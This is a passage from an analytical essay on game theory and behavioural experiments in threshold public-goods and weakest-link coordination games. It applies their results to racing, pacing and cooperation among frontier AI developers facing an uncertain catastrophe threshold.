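Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, tested the effect of an ambiguous threshold in the ten-round game that Milinski and colleagues introduced. Six players again started with €40 each. They saw one another's contributions after every round and could propose a target before rounds 1 and 6. If they missed the threshold, they were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money.

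Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts, spaced €20 apart, from €0 to €240. In the ambiguous version, a student in another room distributed balls among the 13 amounts in any way they liked, without knowing the purpose. At the end of the game, a volunteer drew one ball to determine the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

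An earlier version of the paper, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, gives the results:

| What players knew | Average total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups that gave at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the odds | €101 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Neither | €83 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

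Under ambiguity, early contributions mattered a lot. The group that gave €26 in total had put in €6 in the first round, while the group that gave €118 had put in €14. With so little information about the threshold, players seem to have based their contributions on what others gave. Groups that began with high and evenly shared contributions usually kept them up.

The shape of the probability distribution mattered much less. In another version, players knew that thresholds near €120 were the most likely and extreme ones the least. They gave €99 on average, about the same as players who knew that all 13 possible thresholds were equally likely.

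These results are less bleak than those of the chip game. The threshold could be as high as €240, so the players could guarantee safety only by giving away all their money, which would have left them nothing to protect. The best plan for the group was to contribute €100 and accept a 46% chance of success. Groups that knew the odds contributed very close to €100 on average, although Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that purely self-interested players in a one-round version would contribute at most €40 between them. The average fell well below €100 only when groups did not know the odds.

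Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the game in Australia for *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a study of early warnings. Their groups had an average 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold and 42% when they knew only the odds. Groups in the chip game with a range of 100 to 200 had almost no chance. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that threshold uncertainty reliably harms cooperation, but less so when people play over several rounds.

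The difference in success between the ten-round game and the chip game may owe as much to the lowest possible threshold as to how long the players had to respond to each other. In the ten-round game, the threshold could be as low as zero, so even a small contribution reduced the risk. In the chip game, the first 100 chips did not reduce it at all. Players who were unsure of the threshold contributed similar shares of the maximum in both games, 42% of their money and 39% of their chips, although half of the chips were very cheap.

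### When uncertainty raises contributions

Uncertainty about the threshold can also encourage people to contribute more, as a margin of safety. McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, showed that greater uncertainty raises equilibrium contributions if the public good is valuable enough.

Suppose five people can each pay 1 towards a good worth 4 to each of them. If they know that the good requires three payments, three of them pay in the best equilibrium, because a fourth payment would achieve nothing. If it might require two, three or four payments, with equal odds, a fourth payment raises the chance of success from two-thirds to one, which is worth 1.33 to the payer, so four people pay. If it might require any number from one to five, with equal odds, each payment raises the chance by only a fifth, which is worth 0.8, so nobody pays. But if the good is worth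 6 to each person, each payment is worth 1.2 to the payer, and all five pay.

A little uncertainty raises the amount a group needs for complete safety, and members will contribute that amount as long as the last contribution is worth making. In the chip game, the theory predicts that groups will give 155 chips when the threshold is between 145 and 155, and 150 when they know it is 150. Groups actually gave 154 and 151 on average, though the difference could be due to chance. For any given value of the good, however, growing uncertainty eventually becomes too great for the last contribution to be worth making. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* had reached a similar result in 1990, showing that enough uncertainty always leads to too little being provided.

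Experiments offer some support for the idea that uncertainty can help. In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010), groups of five played with the three ranges in the example above. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, uncertainty reduced cooperation when the good was worth relatively little, but could increase it when the good was worth more. An earlier account of the research, *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004), reported that players' behaviour matched the theory only moderately well.

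Even beyond the dividing line, every group in the chip game gave at least 44 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, 30% of players gave nothing, but 36% gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Developers who behaved this way would take the easy precautions and skip those that slowed them down.

An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared these results with a version of the game that had no threshold, in which each chip brought only the steady €0.05. Groups gave 49 chips on average without a threshold and 77 with an uncertain one, although the theory predicts no contributions in either case. A quarter of the players facing an uncertain threshold bought at least one expensive chip.

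The extra 28 chips were worth €1.40 to each player, which is small compared with a loss of €15. The result suggests that people who face a real danger hold back more if they know it exists, even if they don't know where it begins, but it gives no reason to expect that they will hold back enough.

### Uncertain consequences

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this research to AI. It states that cooperation collapses when people are uncertain about the "location or consequences" of a catastrophic threshold, and cites the 2014 test of the dividing line. The claim is right about location but wrong about consequences. In the 2012 experiment, all ten groups that were unsure only of the size of the loss avoided catastrophe. The 2014 test did not vary the loss, and Barrett and Dannenberg explain there that uncertainty about the loss should not affect behaviour.

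Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference in the 2012 experiment because every possible loss was large enough to deter free riding. With a known threshold of 150, a player who gave nothing instead of 15 chips would have saved €6 and given up €0.75 in benefits, for a gain of €5.25, but the smallest possible loss was €10. If the loss had ranged from zero to €8, with an average of €4, a player who cared only about the average result would have done better to contribute nothing.

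The experiment therefore covers doubt about how severe a serious loss will be, but not about whether one will occur. The groups that faced a 10% risk in the 2008 game all failed, but they had little to gain by succeeding, so their failure does not support Mengesha's claim either.

Mengesha also suggests that the collapse occurs because uncertainty makes each party doubt whether the others will act. Such doubts probably contributed, since trust was lowest where the range was widest. But beyond the dividing line, a player gains by holding back chips even when certain that everyone else will contribute in full.

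This matters for Mengesha's main proposal, a public registry in which developers, governments and others would file plans for what they would do in an emergency. Knowing one another's plans could help parties who want to act together but doubt each other. It would do much less for parties who gain by breaking their word, as most players did when the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Mengesha also suggests that parties put up bonds, which they would forfeit if they broke their promises. In the chip game with that range, a player gained €0.80 by withholding an expensive chip, so to deter this, the player would have had to forfeit more than €0.80 for each chip withheld.

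## How AI competition differs from the climate experiments

In the climate games, only the group's total mattered, so if one player gave less, another could make up the difference, as the fair players in Nottingham did for the extortioners. Most players gained nothing by giving less than the others except the money they saved. In frontier AI, by contrast, a developer that is far enough ahead may cross a danger line alone, however much its rivals hold back, and being ahead is valuable in itself.

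### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so countries' cuts add up. Economists traditionally assumed that all public goods work like this. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other cases. In a weakest-link game, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good the whole group gets. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, retell his example of a flat island where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods if the sea comes over the lowest one. In a best-shot game, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everyone.

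Suppose three developers each provide 10 units of restraint and a fourth provides none. The group has 30 units if contributions add up, 10 under the best-shot rule and none under the weakest-link rule.

If the danger begins at a certain level of capability, restraint in AI is closest to a weakest-link game, because the most advanced system determines whether anyone has reached that level. The earlier example in which all four developers had to hold back was such a game. The match is not exact, because a developer far below that level can race for a while without endangering anyone. Restraint also works partly like a sum if each racing developer adds its own risk. Six developers that each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe create a combined risk of 47%, which falls to 41% if one stops.

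In safety research, one developer's success can be enough, because if it finds a reliable way to control advanced AI and publishes it, all the others can use it. If a solution needs many partial findings, the developers' contributions add up. The weakest link matters again only when developers apply the research, because a safety method protects nobody from a leading developer that ignores it.

Hirshleifer showed that groups fall less far short of the ideal amount of a public good under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and further short under the best-shot rule. An islander who skimps on a dike floods their own house too, whereas a laboratory can wait for another to find the vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed both predictions in games where players moved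 in turn. By this reasoning, developers should be more tempted to free-ride on each other's safety research than on each other's restraint, as long as none of them gains by being ahead.

### Why large groups fall to the lowest level

Players in a weakest-link game have little reason to free-ride, but they have to trust everyone else. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) showed how hard this is for large groups. In its experiments, students at Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student received $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number.

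Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium for any of the seven numbers, because a higher choice costs a player more without raising the minimum, and a lower choice reduces the minimum. The game is therefore an assurance game with more players and more options.

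Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that the lowest choice in a group never exceeded 4 and was 1 in every group after the third round. By the tenth round, 72% of players were choosing 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

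Misunderstanding the game was not why the large groups failed. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) cites a version in which choosing a higher number cost nothing extra. In that version, 84% of players chose 7 at the start, and 96% did by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later experiments. The table shows each group's lowest choice in the fifth round.

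| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Simple arithmetic helps explain the pattern. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, the player must be more than 50% sure that the other person will choose 7. In a group of six, the player must be more than 87% sure of each of the other five, and in a group of 15, more than 95% sure of each of the other 14.

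Group size alone does not produce the collapse. When payoffs depended on the group's middle choice instead of its lowest, groups of nine settled at whatever level they had started from. But Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that people also cooperated less in repeated prisoner's dilemmas as the number of players rose, even though the payoffs for the main outcomes stayed the same.

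The US and Chinese governments resemble a fixed pair, the arrangement in which players did best, while half a dozen companies resemble the groups of six, most of which fell to the lowest level. If each government could control its own companies, the game would have two players instead of about six and would be easier. Having fewer players helps more here than in the threshold games, where a group could still reach the threshold if one member refused to contribute and the others made up the difference.

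Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, report that groups of six in Copenhagen frequently reached the best equilibrium. Talking may help but does not guarantee success. In an experiment that Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit review, groups of nine announced their intended numbers before every round, and only one of eight groups stayed at 7 throughout. In their own experiment, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave players a written recommendation to choose the highest number. When someone also read it aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard it, groups that stayed together overcame the coordination problem. Groups whose members kept changing also needed a bonus.

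Weber started groups with two people and added others at set times until there were 12. When newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group that began with 12 people did either. This might suggest that two leading developers should make a pact and then admit others. But Weber's newcomers waited without playing until they joined, while developers outside a pact could go on racing.

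Riedl and colleagues let players refuse to interact with anyone who chose low numbers. Excluded players could no longer lower anyone else's payoff. They also learned to choose high numbers, so groups of 8 and even 24 quickly reached the best equilibrium. Refusing to deal with an AI developer would not protect others from a global catastrophe that developer caused, so exclusion would help only if it slowed the developer down or made it change course.

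### A gain from being ahead

In the game by van Huyck and colleagues, a player who drops from 7 to 6 while everyone else stays at 7 earns $1.20 rather than $1.30. A frontier developer that deviated from the others like this might instead gain customers, staff or military strength. The chip game by Barrett and Dannenberg also leaves out this gain, because a player who withholds a chip saves its price but wins nothing for being ahead.

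Barrett and Dannenberg do not include such a gain in their formula, but it is easy to add. Let r be what a player gains for each chip withheld. Withholding an expensive chip is then worth cB − b + r instead of cB − b, so the group can sustain full cooperation only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

w = X/(cB − b + r).

With a loss X of €15, a chip cost cB of €1 and a benefit b of €0.05, this gives the following limits:

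| Gain per chip withheld (r) | Gain from giving nothing when the threshold is known | Widest range that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €5.25 | 15.8 chips |
| €0.20 | €8.25 | 13.0 chips |
| €0.40 | €11.25 | 11.1 chips |
| €0.60 | €14.25 | 9.7 chips |

At r = €0.60, a known threshold of 150 chips still supports cooperation, because a player who gives nothing instead of 15 chips gains €14.25 but loses €15. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, however, a player gains €1.55 by withholding the last chip, and giving it is worth only €1.50 to them. The version of the experiment with that range, in which groups gave 154 chips on average, would therefore move to the side of the dividing line where cooperation fails.

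Cooperation fails once r exceeds €0.55 if the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, and only slightly later, above €0.65, if the threshold is known. When r is above €0.60, players gain more by dropping out completely than by withholding one chip, so the limit shrinks faster than the formula implies. A worse catastrophe would offset the gain from being ahead. With r at €0.60, players could sustain full cooperation across the widest range, 100 to 200 chips, if each stood to lose €155, compared with €95 when r is zero.

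This calculation assumes that players keep their gains even if the catastrophe happens. That might be true of a damaging accident, but a developer could not enjoy its lead after human extinction. The more of the gain a catastrophe would destroy, the more it matters whether developers know where the danger begins. If the catastrophe wiped out the whole gain, a known threshold would support cooperation however large r was, because anyone who caused the group to miss it would lose their own gain. Cooperation would still fail in the 145-to-155 version once r exceeded about €0.61, because a player who withheld one chip would have a 90% chance of keeping the gain.

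The weakest-link rule makes cooperation even more fragile. In the chip game, each chip within the range of possible thresholds lowers the risk by the same amount, whatever the other players do. In an AI race with a danger line, a developer that moves ahead of all the others raises the risk. After that, a rival that stays behind the leader gives up its own chance of being ahead without lowering the risk, so one developer's breach can remove the others' reason to hold back.

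### Adding competition to the climate game

The climate game by Mokos and colleagues tested a related kind of gain. In the competitive groups, players who kept more of their money than the others lost a smaller share of it. A player could earn 2,700 units by giving nothing, compared with 1,500 for paying a fair share in a group that succeeded. Without competition, both choices earned 1,500.

Of the 24 groups without competition, 75% reached the target, compared with 50% of the 24 competitive groups. If competition had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The gap was wider among players who were given their money (67% without competition, 33% with it) than among those who earned it (83% and 67%), though each of these four figures comes from only 12 groups. The competitive groups were also slower. None reached the target before the ninth round, while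 some of the other groups reached it in the seventh.

Mokos and colleagues expected competition to reduce success. All these results are in that direction, but none is strong enough to show that it did. The formula with r describes what self-interested players would do, but players in the competitive groups that succeeded were more generous than that.

In the climate experiment, a player's rank mattered only if the group failed. Keeping more money than the others worked like insurance, just as a rich country can protect itself from a warmer climate better than a poor one can. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, expect to profit from a lead mainly if no catastrophe happens, and the experiment offered no extra reward for being ahead when the group succeeded.

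### An AI race in the laboratory

The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did compete for such a reward. Each played a company in an online race against one other player. In every round, a safe move took a company one step forward and an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, on top of the small payoffs from each round. If they tied, the players split the prize.

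The winner also risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. A company that had made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If half its moves had been unsafe, it faced half that risk.

These rules made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round game against a rival that always played safe, a company could win the whole prize with a single unsafe move. Even in the 90% version, that move carried a 10% risk and raised the company's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. But if both companies made only unsafe moves in that version, each could expect about 7 units.

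Before collecting data, the experimenters registered a plan to compare the 60% and 90% versions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, unsafe moves made up 55.8% of choices in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played.

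The experimenters added the 10% version later, and participants in it made unsafe moves 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The three versions ran at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

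The experimenters then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that a participant's odds of making an unsafe move roughly doubled if their rival had made one in the previous round. Unsafe play may spread from one competitor to the other, or some pairs may have been more aggressive throughout. The link narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs.

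The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker, despite the study's title. When both players had just made safe moves, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe ones, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the trend was reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Every player had a rival, so nobody can tell from these data how much unsafe play there would have been without competition.

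The experiment's biggest limitation for studying AI catastrophe, which the experimenters acknowledge, is that the risk was private. A setback hit only the winner, or both players if they tied, and a loser kept its payoffs from the rounds. A company's unsafe moves could deprive its rival of the prize but could not expose that rival to a disaster. The experiment therefore resembles a race in which a company may ruin itself by releasing a faulty product. It does not test whether people hold back when one competitor's recklessness could ruin everyone.

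Making the risk shared could make players more or less cautious. They might hold back more because an unsafe move would also harm someone else and might provoke a response that endangered both players. But a player whose rival was already racing would have less to gain from playing safe, because it would no longer protect them from disaster.

### Testing a shared catastrophe

An experiment could settle this by combining the AI race with the chip game. Players would advance along a track, and whoever was ahead at the end would win a prize. The track would have a danger line, and if any player crossed it, all of them would lose their earnings. Some groups would know exactly where the line was, while others would know only that it lay within a certain range.

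The experimenters would also vary the size of the prize and offer no prize to some groups. If the reasoning about r is right, a moderate prize should do little damage when players know where the line is, but lead them to cross it when they know only roughly. The experimenters could isolate the effect of sharing the risk by adding a version in which only the player who crossed the line lost anything. They could also compare pairs with groups of six to see whether the results of van Huyck and colleagues still hold when players gain from being ahead.

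Such an experiment would need about 60 groups in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 75% to 50%. The comparison by Mokos and colleagues had 24 groups on each side. Testing a known and an uncertain line, each with and without a prize, would require four versions and 1,440 people in groups of six.

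## Racing and pacing over time

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents a theoretical model of two firms racing with a shared danger threshold, in which both the race and the threshold change over time. As safety research advances, each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, so it can react to what the other does.

### A line that moves

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability is above the level of safety, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Two firms that are level with safety can avoid all risk by pacing, or developing at speed g.

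A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, if only one firm gains 0.1 units of capability, its profits rise 22% and its rival's fall about 10%. If both gain 0.1, each firm's profits rise about 11%. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. They care about disaster only because it ends their profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

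The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes while the leader is above the line. At a hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster within 0.1 time units is about 9%. The hazard may be constant above the line or rise with distance from it, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth exactly what it is worth under the true hazard. If V is the value of endless racing for two firms that start level with each other and with safety, per unit of current profit, then

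effective hazard = 1/V − (r − α + β).

When the hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals the actual hazard. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 6.41 per unit of distance has an effective hazard of 0.9.

### When firms race and when they pace

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this extra growth, both firms prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing.

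The other cutoff applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that is certain to keep racing. Slowing to speed g removes the hazard while the leader stays ahead, but lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival won't.

Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the level of safety, and that are best responses from every position the firms could be in. They compare racing everywhere with a pacing strategy and find three regions:

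| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Mutual pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40 per unit of current profit. Mutual racing at a constant hazard λ is worth 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3, 0.345 at 0.9 and 0.3125 at 1.2. The firms race at a hazard of 0.3, may race or pace at 0.9, and pace at 1.2.

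Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down so that it can. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the safety line, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and both then race, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. If both pace after drawing level, it gets 0.370. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

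The firms must also start close enough to the line, because in this model systems already above it remain hazardous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 time units. Otherwise they keep racing, even under the pacing strategy. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit rises only to 0.19. For comparison, the profits of two racing firms double every 0.69 time units, so firms that first consider pacing after a fairly short race may find it no longer worthwhile.

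### Arms race or assurance game?

The middle region looks like an assurance game, but the resemblance is imperfect. Suppose each firm had to choose speed 1 or speed g at the start and keep to it forever. The payoffs, in the usual notation, would be:

| Hazard | R | T | P | S | Game if choices are final | Equilibria if firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Racing only |
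| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms are in Deadlock rather than an arms race, because they prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. At 0.9, they would be in an arms race if their choices were final, since a firm that raced alone would get 0.417 instead of 0.40. They can pace only because a rival that sees the breach starts racing too, which cuts the cheater's payoff to 0.345. This works like the threat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the rival reacts at once, so the cheater never gets a profitable first round. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs therefore do not depend on how patient the firms are.

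At 1.2, unconditional racing fails because a firm with a small lead would rather slow down. When two firms are exactly level, the danger stays the same if only one slows, much as in Tan's model of a developer whose rival is sure to deploy. The "pacing only" result therefore depends on requiring each firm's strategy to be sensible from every position, including ones that two level racers would never reach.

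### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers usually test and use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, L. A new capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after this delay. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now at full speed.

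With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, their formula makes cheating worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

With no delay, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as mutual racing. As the delay L grows, the value of cheating approaches 0.417, which is what it would be if the rival never found out. It passes 0.40, the value of mutual pacing, when L is about 0.61. By then the cheater has a lead of 0.30, which makes its profits 36% higher than they would be if its rival were level. If progress stays hidden for longer than this, both firms still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but each would gain by cheating, so the game is an arms race again.

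The same calculation for other hazards gives the longest delay at which pacing survives:

| Constant hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Firms that only slightly prefer pacing to racing can sustain pacing only if they see each other's progress almost immediately. Above a hazard of 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. In this version, Fudenberg and Koh check only whether a firm would gain by departing from the path both are following. Under that weaker test, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard.

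They suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal research. The model probably overstates the reward for cheating in one respect, because it treats unreleased AI models as harmless. If an AI model could cause a disaster before release, the cheater would face that danger before earning anything.

Full publication would go further than inspection. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research moves the whole industry closer to danger, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

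Seeing more of a rival's conduct does not always help, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms stop for good and may face a rival that never does. In one of their examples, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping against a rival that never does 0.74. Because the reward for stopping together is so large, even a little trust can be enough. If each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the outcome depends on how long a firm takes, on average, to learn that the other has stopped:

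| Average time to detection | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | They may stop at once or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| Less than 0.56 | They have some chance of stopping in every equilibrium |

When a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so two firms that expect each other to stop will both stop. At intermediate delays, waiting is safe enough to tempt both firms, but the delay is still too long for either to risk stopping first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a longer delay can only make pacing harder. In that model, firms can speed up again after slowing down, and neither suspects the other of being unable to stop.

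### Can faster safety research end the race?

Faster safety research lets firms develop more quickly without crossing the line, so they give up less by pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium when g is below 0.1. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only equilibrium when g is above 0.55.

This encouraging result depends on a hazard that jumps to its full level as soon as the leader crosses the line. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises with distance past the line, racing firms stay close to the line when g is nearly 1, so the danger of racing shrinks along with its advantage. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. For example, if the hazard rises by 3 per unit of distance, and α, β and r are as before, both equilibria exist at g = 0.5 and at every higher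 speed below 1. More safety research would make pacing more rewarding, but the firms would still need a reason to expect each other to pace.

The model also treats safety progress as free. If two pacing firms could raise g from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of pacing to each would rise by about 4%, from 0.40 to 0.417. A firm acting alone would not pay more than its own gain for this improvement, even though the two together gain twice as much, so shared safety research again faces a free-rider problem.

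Safety research also takes computing power away from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra power should come from customers or from capability research. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this chance to 51%, while customers lose about two months' worth of service. A regulator makes the choice, so the company does not have to worry about a rival that refuses to do the same.

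Competing laboratories may offset part of any gain in safety by moving faster. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if their speed did not change. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the risk to 54%, but the laboratories put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. That response is partly an artefact of the model, in which serving customers earns them nothing.

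No one knows in advance how much safety a given amount of research will produce. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both a cap on risk and a limit on delay only if it knows a lower bound on the productivity of safety research. Two firms that agreed to develop at speed g would have the same difficulty if g turned out to be lower than they thought.

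### Learning by waiting

A shared safety line makes sense if developers publish what they learn about safety. Otherwise, each one's safety depends on its own understanding. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this case with two states competing to be the first to deploy a powerful technology. In each period they may learn more about the technology, and each decides whether to deploy it now or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state that waits until it reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, but its rival may win first. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, where e is the level of enmity and always below 1.

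Safety improvements can backfire in this model. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which a state that is behind does not deploy at all. Research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore eliminate this more cautious equilibrium and make a disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements would still reduce the danger. If enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, in which case any improvement helps.

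The two models also differ on competitors that fall behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower can race without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's distance from the line. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind may be the most dangerous one, because it understands its own technology least. If enmity is high and the follower's technology works well enough to give it a real chance of winning, it gambles, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, letting the follower catch up, as the pacing strategy requires, would make both safer. But if enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower holds back as long as it is behind, and helping it catch up would increase the risk.

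### More than two firms

Half a dozen companies are building frontier AI, and Gan's model suggests that the difference between two and four could be large:

| Racing laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

With more rivals, each laboratory can win customers from more competitors by speeding up, and it bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

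In Gan's model, laboratories choose one level of research at the start and keep to it, so they cannot respond to each other in the way that sustains pacing. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can respond to each other, and the argument for stopping extends to any number of them because each firm that stops publicly can expect the rest to follow until all have stopped. This argument holds only if every firm is rational and watches the others, which becomes less likely as the number of firms grows.

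### A line that both firms can see

Pacing also requires the firms to know where the safety line is. Suppose they develop at speed g, believing they are on the line when they are slightly above it. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they face the full danger while growing slowly, and pacing is worth only 0.294 to each, less than the 0.345 they would get by racing. If they could never discover the mistake, they would still prefer pacing as long as the chance of being above the line was below 52%. Small errors would do much less harm if the hazard rose gradually from the line.

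Disagreement between the firms about where the line is may do more harm than shared uncertainty about it. A firm that places the line higher than its rival will move ahead in good faith, but the rival will see this as a breach and start to race.

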